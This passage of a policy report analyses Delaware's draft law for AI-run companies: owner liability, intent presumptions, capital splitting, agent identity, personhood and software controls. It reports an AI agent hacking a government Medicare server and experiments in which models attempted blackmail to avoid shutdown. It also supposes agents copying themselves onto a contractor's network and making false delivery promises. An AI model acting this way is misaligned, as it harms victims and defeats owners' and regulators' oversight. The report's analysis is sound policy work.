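| The agent causes harm while the AIC has too little capital | Possibly. A claimant could argue that the AIC was only the member's tool or legal agent |
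| The member uses the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law" | Yes |
| The member lets the AIC do business that it knows, or should know, is outside the AIC's stated purpose | Yes |
| The member's own conduct breaks a legal duty | Possibly, under ordinary law |

The draft's exception for a "willful violation of law" includes violations by someone who merely "should have known" that the law prohibited what they were doing. This is broader than the usual legal meaning of "willful", which is deliberate. A member who gave an agent a plainly illegal task could not safely rely on having avoided finding out about the law.

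The member is best protected when the agent breaks the law on its own initiative. For example, the agent of an AIC that exists to research medical spending might break into a government server to collect statistics, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia. If the member had no reason to expect this and the AIC had enough capital, the government could generally collect only from the AIC. The government might still have a claim against the member for choosing or supervising the agent carelessly, since the draft keeps liability for a person's own conduct. A separate developer could also face a claim, but the draft has no rule on when developers are responsible.

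Two provisions of the draft may conflict. The member must add money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalized, and the AIC's creditors can enforce this duty. Read literally, the duty would make the member cover nearly all of the loss if the AIC in the earlier example caused $5 million of damage, because the AIC's liabilities would rise by that amount. The limit on liability would then give the member little protection. Yet under another provision, the member is not liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the member. The drafters probably did not intend to remove this protection. They should say how far the duty to add money goes, and whether a member can end it by closing the AIC.

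### What the agent knows and intends

Section 81-103 of the draft deals with the difficulty of proving a state of mind when no human made the decision. It presumes that an AI agent intended every act it took or told someone else to take, and any consequence that "an ordinarily prudent individual" could reasonably have foreseen.

Suppose an AI agent managing a parts supplier promises delivery by Friday to win an order, although its database shows the parts will arrive a week later. The buyer has to close a production line and sues for fraud. Under ordinary law, the buyer would have to prove that somebody at the supplier knew the promise was false and meant to deceive. Under the draft, the court would start by presuming that the agent intended to make the promise and intended the buyer to rely on it. Because the manager is the AIC's legal agent, the court could then attribute this intent to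 the company, much as American courts have attributed employees' intent to their employers since the railway rebate case of 1909.

A related presumption would treat both the agent and the AIC as knowing any fact that the agent holds or "can derive from" its structure, abilities and training. That is reasonable for a delivery date in the company's own records. But a modern model has learned from a large part of the internet, and could perhaps derive many facts that it never considered when it acted. An AIC might therefore be presumed to know about an obscure patent or a safety warning in a foreign newspaper, whereas a human manager is not presumed to remember everything they have ever read.

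The draft does not specify what evidence would defeat either presumption. An AIC might produce the agent's records to show that it made an innocent mistake, but an AI model's written reasoning does not always reveal why the model acted. Judges would have to decide how much weight to give that reasoning.

The intent presumption would also do little to help prosecutors. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The jury could have thought this meant the state didn't have to prove intent. A prosecutor who relied on Delaware's very similar wording against an AIC would probably meet the same objection.

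John Nay, one of the proposal's main supporters, also co-wrote *The Phantom Agent*. Delaware's presumption is simpler than the test that paper proposes, because the presumption applies to everything the agent does.

### A test with businesses only

The Delaware General Assembly's draft would allow AICs only in a *regulatory sandbox*, a temporary programme in which the state relaxes some rules for selected companies and monitors the results. Filing papers would therefore not be enough to form an AIC. The programme would last 30 months, and each company would have up to 24 months to finish its test.

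A committee would choose the companies. Its ten voting members would include the Secretary of State as chair, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court, or their delegates. Applicants would list the Delaware rules they wanted waived, and the agency responsible for a rule could refuse. Criminal and consumer protection law would still apply. Each applicant would need a plan for ending the test and the technical ability to shut down its agent.

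Before doing business with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose:

- who its member is and how to contact them
- its registration number
- that the law limits its member's liability
- that Delaware does not endorse it
- that the test is temporary, and when it should end
- where to complain
- that any dispute over the transaction must go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law.

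A supplier deciding whether to give an AIC 60 days to pay would also want to know how much capital the AIC has. The list does not include capital, although the committee could add it.

The sandbox rules are narrower than the general rules for AICs. A human being could own an AIC under the general definition, but only companies and other organisations could apply to join the sandbox, and they could test their agents only with other organisations. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) begins with Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna sets prices, manages the stock and hires employees. As drafted, the Delaware sandbox seems to exclude such a shop, because the shop's customers are individuals.

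Limiting the test to businesses is a sensible precaution, since they can usually judge a contract better than shoppers. It will also make the results less informative about consumers. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that studied the plan, has presented unaccountable AI agents as a problem for "ordinary Delawareans", according to Spotlight Delaware. An AIC could still harm those people as bystanders, and they would not have received any of the disclosures.

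Outsiders may find it hard to check how the test is going. Records that companies give the committee would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Courts could not use the usual procedure to review the committee's decisions to admit or reject applicants, and the draft allows no other appeal. The committee would have to publish a final report, but interim reports would be optional. The Chief Justice's role is also awkward, because the same person could help admit a company and later hear a case about it on appeal from the Court of Chancery to the Delaware Supreme Court.

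### The argument over the AIC

Nay and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, made the case for the AIC in Fortune in July (*Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, 2026). They argue that autonomous commerce is already possible and that banning it would not work. If the United States offers it no lawful way to operate, they expect it to move offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. They say a recognisable legal form would make an agent's conduct traceable and create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach".

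The traceability argument is persuasive for companies that join, because a claimant would have a registered name, a record of the agent's actions and some money to pursue. But joining is voluntary, and people who want to hide an agent offshore have no reason to apply.

Whether an AIC gives claimants a better target depends on what the owner would have done without one. If a business would have used the agent directly, claimants could have pursued the business and all its assets, so an AIC would leave them with less. If the owner would have put the agent in an ordinary company with almost no money, the AIC's capital, records and presumptions would leave claimants better off. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's principal author, told Spotlight Delaware that companies would join to test an autonomous business with limited liability, which suggests that both kinds of owner might apply.

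The supporters also have interests in the plan. Nay is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which builds AI for legal and compliance work and leads the public-private partnership developing the framework. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that one co-author would run the programme and the other founded the firm building it. Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee, appoint two of its members and set the minimum capital. She has also said fees from a new kind of company would be a "huge benefit" to the state, which already gets about a third of its revenue from company taxes and fees. These interests are a reason to want more of the programme's records in public, though they don't make the supporters' arguments wrong.

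James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer about Delaware's plan on 26 October 2026. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), he objected that the plan could protect owners and investors from liability for harmful actions. He asked for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states may do with AI. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the protection for owners too generous and poorly justified.

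Comer's objection is strongest where an agent does serious harm that its owner did not foresee. The exceptions for fraud and deliberate lawbreaking would not help the victims, and the AIC's capital might not cover their losses. The objection is weaker as a description of the whole draft, because owners who misuse or underfund an AIC could lose their protection. Requiring insurance, or a minimum amount of capital that rises with the damage an agent could do, would answer much of the objection.

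Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. Comer will probably lose the chairmanship in January, when Democrats take control of the House, so the threat of federal legislation may fade before Delaware's lawmakers debate the plan. On 19 November 2026 Quinn reported that the bill was still a draft that nobody had introduced. State Representative Cyndie Romer has said the legislature will not consider it until 2027. The bill would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each chamber, because it includes a new tax of $1,000 a year on every AIC.

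### Registering agents

Kevin Werbach of the Wharton School argues in *Agents, Inc* that existing tort, contract and agency law cannot close the accountability gap on their own, because they depend on conditions that are missing when an AI agent acts. Someone must be able to identify who is responsible, trace what caused the harm and establish what authority the agent had. If the agent handles money or poses significant risks, there must also be funds to pay for the damage. He proposes a three-tier registration system.

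The AIC would meet each of these conditions for the few companies in the sandbox. Its registration number leads to the member, the manager's signed records help trace causes, the statement of purpose limits the agent's authority, and the minimum capital provides some funds. Registration could in principle do the same for agents whose owners do not want limited liability or a new company. Delaware's draft combines traceability with limited liability, but a state can require an agent to be traceable without limiting its owner's liability.

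However, registering agents is harder than registering companies. An owner can run a thousand copies of an agent for an afternoon, or replace the model behind it overnight, and a regulator would have to decide whether each copy or version needed its own entry. Delaware avoids this problem by registering the company and letting the member change the agent, provided that the company's operating agreement still accurately summarizes the agent's abilities. Any compulsory register would also need a way to find unregistered agents.

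## Where do the comparisons with AI agents hold, and where do they fail?

An AI agent resembles a company's manager in some ways and an engineered seed, a crypto token or a gig worker in others. None of these comparisons holds for every property that matters legally, so it helps to test them one property at a time.

### One agent or many?

Delaware's register lists nearly 2.3 million businesses, according to Quinn. Anyone who wants to sue one can look up its name and find out where to send the papers. A company remains the same legal entity even if all its owners and employees change, just as a college kept its land when a trustee died.

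An AI agent has no such fixed identity. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which someone lets an agent speed up their home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and sends cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection. Even the number of AI actors is unclear, because the copies could count as one agent or as many.

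Arbel and his co-authors describe two tasks for the law. *Thin identification* connects everything an AI system does to a responsible human, much as banks have to know who their customers are. *Thick identification* sorts AI systems into stable units that each pursue a consistent set of goals. They think the AI systems matter too, because agents make many decisions that nobody sees or approves, though many legal scholars have thought only the humans matter. They expect a capable agent to avoid conduct if the penalty is losing something it needs, but this works only if the penalty falls on the right agent.

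One proposal is the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. The owners would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and the manager could grant other agents limited permissions, such as spending up to $500 on advertising. A contract or payment would count as the A-corp's own only if it carried the certificate. The certificate would provide thin identification because it can be traced to the owners.

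Thick identification is supposed to develop by itself. The A-corp would own the money and computing power that its agents need, whatever their goals. A manager that gave broad permissions to an agent with different goals could lose these resources, so it would have a reason to check agents' goals carefully. A-corps that checked badly would go bankrupt, and the survivors would behave like single actors and respond to fines.

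The thin half of this plan extends what company registers already do, so the comparison with corporations holds well here. But an agent needs a certificate only for acts that require legal recognition. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare website did not need anyone to recognise its authority, and an A-corp's agent could do the same without showing a certificate. Thieves could also steal certificates, as a hacker stole a bZx developer's access keys. Arbel and colleagues do not think voluntary adoption would be enough, and they discuss legal mandates. The thick half is a prediction about how future agents will behave in a market, but human companies already have strong reasons to supervise their staff and employees still defraud them.

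Genetically modified crops are a better comparison for copying. Regulators review an engineered change once instead of inspecting every plant that inherits it. A government could review an AI model once and treat all copies alike. This approach would work for faults in the model itself, but two copies with different instructions, tools and memories can behave far more differently than two maize plants of the same variety.

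### Who has the money to pay?

Delaware's draft relies on minimum capital requirements to protect the people an AIC harms. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that such requirements become ineffective when companies cost almost nothing to create, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026).

Suppose the law requires $100,000 of capital for each agent, and a business runs 100 agents. One of them causes $2 million of damage.

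| How the owner arranges the business | Capital in the company at fault | Victims receive | Victims lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company with 100 agents | $10 million | $2 million | Nothing |
| 20 companies with five agents each | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| 100 companies with one agent each | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1.9 million |

The owner invests $10 million in each case, but splitting the business into separate companies puts most of that money out of the victims' reach. Even when each company has five agents, the victims bear three-quarters of the loss.

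Owners were splitting businesses into separate companies to limit their liability long before AI. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man was hit by a New York taxi owned by one of ten companies with the same shareholder. Each company owned two cabs and carried only the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that splitting the business this way was not enough to make the shareholder pay. AI agents make the method cheaper, because a new company would not need another driver, car or office. Delaware's sandbox would limit the problem for now, since a committee must approve participants and the Delaware General Assembly's draft requires a separate application for each innovation.

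Zucca also argues that agents built on the same model can fail together. Suppose 1,000 companies, all with different owners, each have a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of damage in a year. If their failures are independent, about ten companies will cause damage in a typical year, and a shared insurance fund of $20 million will be too small less than once in 500 years. If all the failures come from one defect in a shared model, all 1,000 companies will cause damage in the same year, about once in 100 years. The average yearly loss is still $10 million, but the fund covers only 2 percent of the $1 billion of damage in that year.

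Ordinary insurance rules could fail to cover this danger. Some require insurers to hold enough capital to survive 99.5 percent of years. If the shared defect appeared only once in 250 years, an insurer could meet that standard without setting aside any capital for the defect.

Zucca therefore wants courts to add together the liability of companies under common control. He would also make developers liable for harm that defects in their models cause, and require them to hold capital to pay for it. He compares a developer to a lender that bundles its loans and sells them to investors. Regulators often make such a lender keep at least 5 percent of the risk. Zucca calculates that a developer would have to bear nearly all the loss that the agents' owners could not cover, because only the developer can fix the model.

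The comparison with corporations holds for splitting, a problem company law has never fully solved, but is weaker for shared defects. Companies can also fail together, as banks did in 2008, but their employees do not usually all make the same mistake on the same day.

### Who is in charge?

Companies are groups of people, and their decisions can usually be traced to some of those people. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, thinks the comparison with AI fails here, because an AI system is something people made, and even its makers may not understand why it acted as it did. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to seek compensation from the car, which owns nothing. Chesterman would strengthen existing law by requiring traceable software, human oversight and money set aside for damage. He accepts that states could create company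 structures for AI if any limit on liability were transparent.

Courts can also punish a corporation's human managers. In the railway rebate case of 1909, the trial court convicted a manager as well as the company. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that "you cannot put an AI system in jail." A fine could still reach the owner's money, but not if the owner has limited liability and has put little into the company.

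Under current law, a company may not need a human manager. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) cites a 2023 essay, which Nay co-wrote, arguing that the law of several states does not clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company alone. Starting one may be harder. Government Technology reports that Patibanda-Sanchez told Delaware's AI Commission that an agent probably could not form an LLC, because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. So Chesterman's contrast, which has fit companies in the past, may soon not fit all of them.

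Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose AI personhood of any kind. They distinguish natural persons, who have rights because of what they are, from juristic persons such as companies, which have rights because granting them is useful. They argue that natural personhood requires a lasting, unified consciousness and that current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious at all. This argument does not rule out juristic personhood, since companies became legal persons without being conscious. Against juristic personhood, Hoel and Aguirre argue that almost any rights for AI would lead to more, until humans had lost control.

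Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, sees Delaware's plan as a shortcut to rights for AI. Companies have gained many of the rights of people over several centuries, including the right to spend money on elections, and he thinks an AI agent running a company would inherit all of them. He also notes that AI systems are easier to mistake for people than companies are, and can argue for their own rights.

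Hoel's concern is reasonable, because an agent that controls a company's bank account can use many of the company's rights in practice, even though the rights would legally belong to the company and the owner could replace the agent. The history of corporations only partly supports the slippery-slope argument. Companies gained constitutional protections one after another, with the help of well-paid lawyers. But the US Supreme Court refused them the privilege against self-incrimination in 1906 and "personal privacy" under the Freedom of Information Act in 2011, and no American state lets them vote in its general elections. Each right needed its own decision, and lawmakers could also decide on each right separately for AI-run companies.

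*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) treats AI-run companies as less of a concern, because a state can dissolve any company it creates. Natural persons are different, because a state may not cancel their basic rights. But dissolving a company would not turn off the software that ran it. Delaware's draft addresses this by requiring participants to be able to shut down their agents, which helps only while every copy runs on computers they can reach.

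The writers most sceptical of comparing companies with AI agents mostly want the same safeguards. Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons keep control of AI systems, that governments register those systems, and that courts be able to read the systems' decisions. Chesterman recommends much the same, although he is less hostile to using a company form for AI systems.

### Were earlier company forms doubted and then adopted?

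Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say that the public benefit corporation, the series LLC and the modern corporation all met opposition at first and later became common. They present the AIC as the next in this line. The ordinary LLC, which they do not mention, gives their claim some support. The IRS at first proposed to tax LLCs as corporations, but every state eventually passed an LLC law.

But the LLC took 19 years to spread that far, and few businesses used it until the tax rules became favourable. Opposition had mainly been about tax and faded once the tax authority was satisfied. The main objection to the AIC is that victims may go unpaid, which would not be resolved by a favourable ruling from another agency or by growing popularity with owners.

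The argument also starts from successful company forms, which makes success look more likely than it is. Even if all of them were once controversial, most controversial forms could still have failed. Italy abolished its project contracts in 2015, and hardly anyone in Spain registered as a dependent self-employed worker. Those were categories of worker, but they show that people can misuse or ignore a new legal status.

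Another reason the series LLC is an awkward precedent is that it lets one company divide itself into compartments, so that creditors of one compartment cannot take the assets of another. Zucca warns about this kind of splitting. Delaware's draft even includes such compartments in its definition of an "entity" for the sandbox.

### A status between tool and person

In a 2015 case about two chimpanzees, a New York judge wrote that there is "no 'in-between' position of personhood". In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) quote her to show how firmly most legal systems divide the world into subjects, which have rights and duties, and objects, which do not. They think courts can treat today's AI systems as objects, but expect this to lead to contradictions later, for example when people try to leave an inheritance to a companion robot.

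The judge's statement fits corporations badly, because a company is a "person" under one constitutional amendment and not under another. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can separate and assign as needed. This is close to Dewey's view and describes how courts have treated companies for two centuries.

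*Beyond Tools and Persons* (Ning and Ding, 2026) proposes three fixed tiers. An assessor would score each AI system as minimal, moderate or deep on four scales: computation, physical presence, social involvement and independent thinking.

| Tier | Example | Proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Confined actor | Factory robot arm | Stricter product liability and safety certification |
| Socially aware interactor | AI tutor or care robot | Duties of care towards users, transparency, some protection from arbitrary shutdown |
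| Fully integrated agent | A future system that runs a city's infrastructure | Limited legal personhood with continuing oversight |

Tiers would let rules become stricter as systems become more independent. But the intermediate worker categories suggest that companies will aim for the cheapest tier. Deliveroo rewrote a contract clause shortly before a hearing on its riders' status, and an AI company could similarly delete an agent's memory each night to keep its social score low. If the top tier let an agent owe its own debts, some companies would aim for that tier instead. Three tiers also create two boundaries to argue about, as in British employment law.

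Ning and Ding would reassess a system after major updates, after a period such as 12 months, or when users report that their relationship with it has changed. This avoids the problem of the American plant-pest rule, which nobody had to reconsider for decades. But it creates a great deal of work. In their example, a cleaning robot becomes an old person's main companion without any technical change. The same model might only vacuum floors in another home, so an assessor would have to examine households as well as robots.

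The comparison with workers fails in one important respect, because an AI agent has no legal standing to dispute its tier. A misclassified driver can complain, join a union or sue, and many of the rulings on gig work exist because drivers did. Enforcement for AI agents would depend instead on regulators and on people the agents had harmed. Ontario's approach of giving neighbouring categories the same key rights could still help, because companies would have less reason to fight over tiers if victims could recover the same compensation in every tier.

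### Ten times in a year

Most of the things being classified in the earlier disputes changed slowly while lawyers argued about them. An Uber driver did much the same job in 2020 as in 2012. Europe's GMO directive was 22 years old when CRISPR gene editing arrived.

AI agents are changing much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which mostly involve software. If the trend continues, the length will grow roughly tenfold each year.

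| Legal step | Time | Growth in task length at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, from proposal to enactment | Just under 9 months | About 5 times |
| The longest test allowed for one company in Delaware's sandbox | 24 months | About 100 times |
| The EU's AI Act, from proposal to enactment | 38 months | About 1,500 times |
| Median time to a first official position in the twelve earlier disputes | 5.5 years | About 330,000 times |

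The last row extends the current trend and is not a forecast. The best public models can now do tasks that would take a person up to 27 hours, and multiplying that by 330,000 gives more than 4,000 years of full-time work. The trend will probably slow, or the measure will stop meaning much, long before then. But even two years of the trend would matter. A company that entered Delaware's test with an agent capable of 27-hour tasks could leave it when agents were doing 2,700-hour tasks, each more than a year's work for one person. The committee's final report might then describe agents that were no longer in use.

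Legal scholarship has the same problem. Early in 2026, Arbel and colleagues cited software tasks nearly five hours long as evidence of what AI systems could do. METR has since changed its tasks, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the older one is clearly out of date.

Some rules can remain useful even as AI agents improve quickly. The ruling that held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's mistake depended on whose website it was, so it would have applied equally to a more capable chatbot. Rules that depend on capability, such as a computing threshold, a list of permitted tasks or a minimum amount of capital, are more likely to become outdated. They can be sensible when lawmakers choose them and badly wrong two years later. Task length is also an imperfect guide to legal risk, because an agent that can work for 27 hours is not necessarily 27 times as likely to hurt someone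 as an agent that can work for one.

### Controlling agents through software

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that much of this debate is misdirected because agents are software, and lawyers should not try to control software with incentives and penalties designed for people. Desai and Riedl instead use the law of agency as a list of problems to prevent, such as agents exceeding their authority, and then look for engineering solutions.

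Desai and Riedl's main example is the *application programming interface* (API), a set of requests that one program will accept from another. Some scholars fear that an agent could misread an instruction and order a thousand pizzas. A restaurant's API could refuse any order above twenty, or require the customer to confirm it, whatever the agent was trying to do. Desai and Riedl consider such controls arguably stronger than the law's control over a human agent, who can break a rule before facing the consequences.

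Desai and Riedl also rely on *value alignment*, which means training a model to act in line with human values. They find one gap in it, which is that computer scientists have not built in the duty human agents owe their principals to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest. They want computer scientists to add this duty. They also want AI agents to explain their actions, so that users could reverse a mistake or stop it in advance.

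This is the opposite of the A-corp, which is supposed to make agents obey the law by giving them something to lose. Arbel and colleagues reply, in effect, that nobody fully controls an agent's goals. They cite experiments in which AI models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Penalties for agents might help while training is unreliable, but only with agents that understand them and care about losing resources. They would add little if training were reliable.

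Software controls have a practical advantage over new legal persons and new tiers because an engineer can change an API in an afternoon. They work best where both sides have built their systems carefully. The agent in the Medicare breach got around the limits on what the server was supposed to accept, so a well-designed interface elsewhere would not have helped. Somebody still has to pay when the controls fail. Desai and Riedl mention a business owner who honoured the wrong prices that AI tools had quoted to customers. Another owner might refuse, and a court would then have to decide whether the agent's offer was binding.
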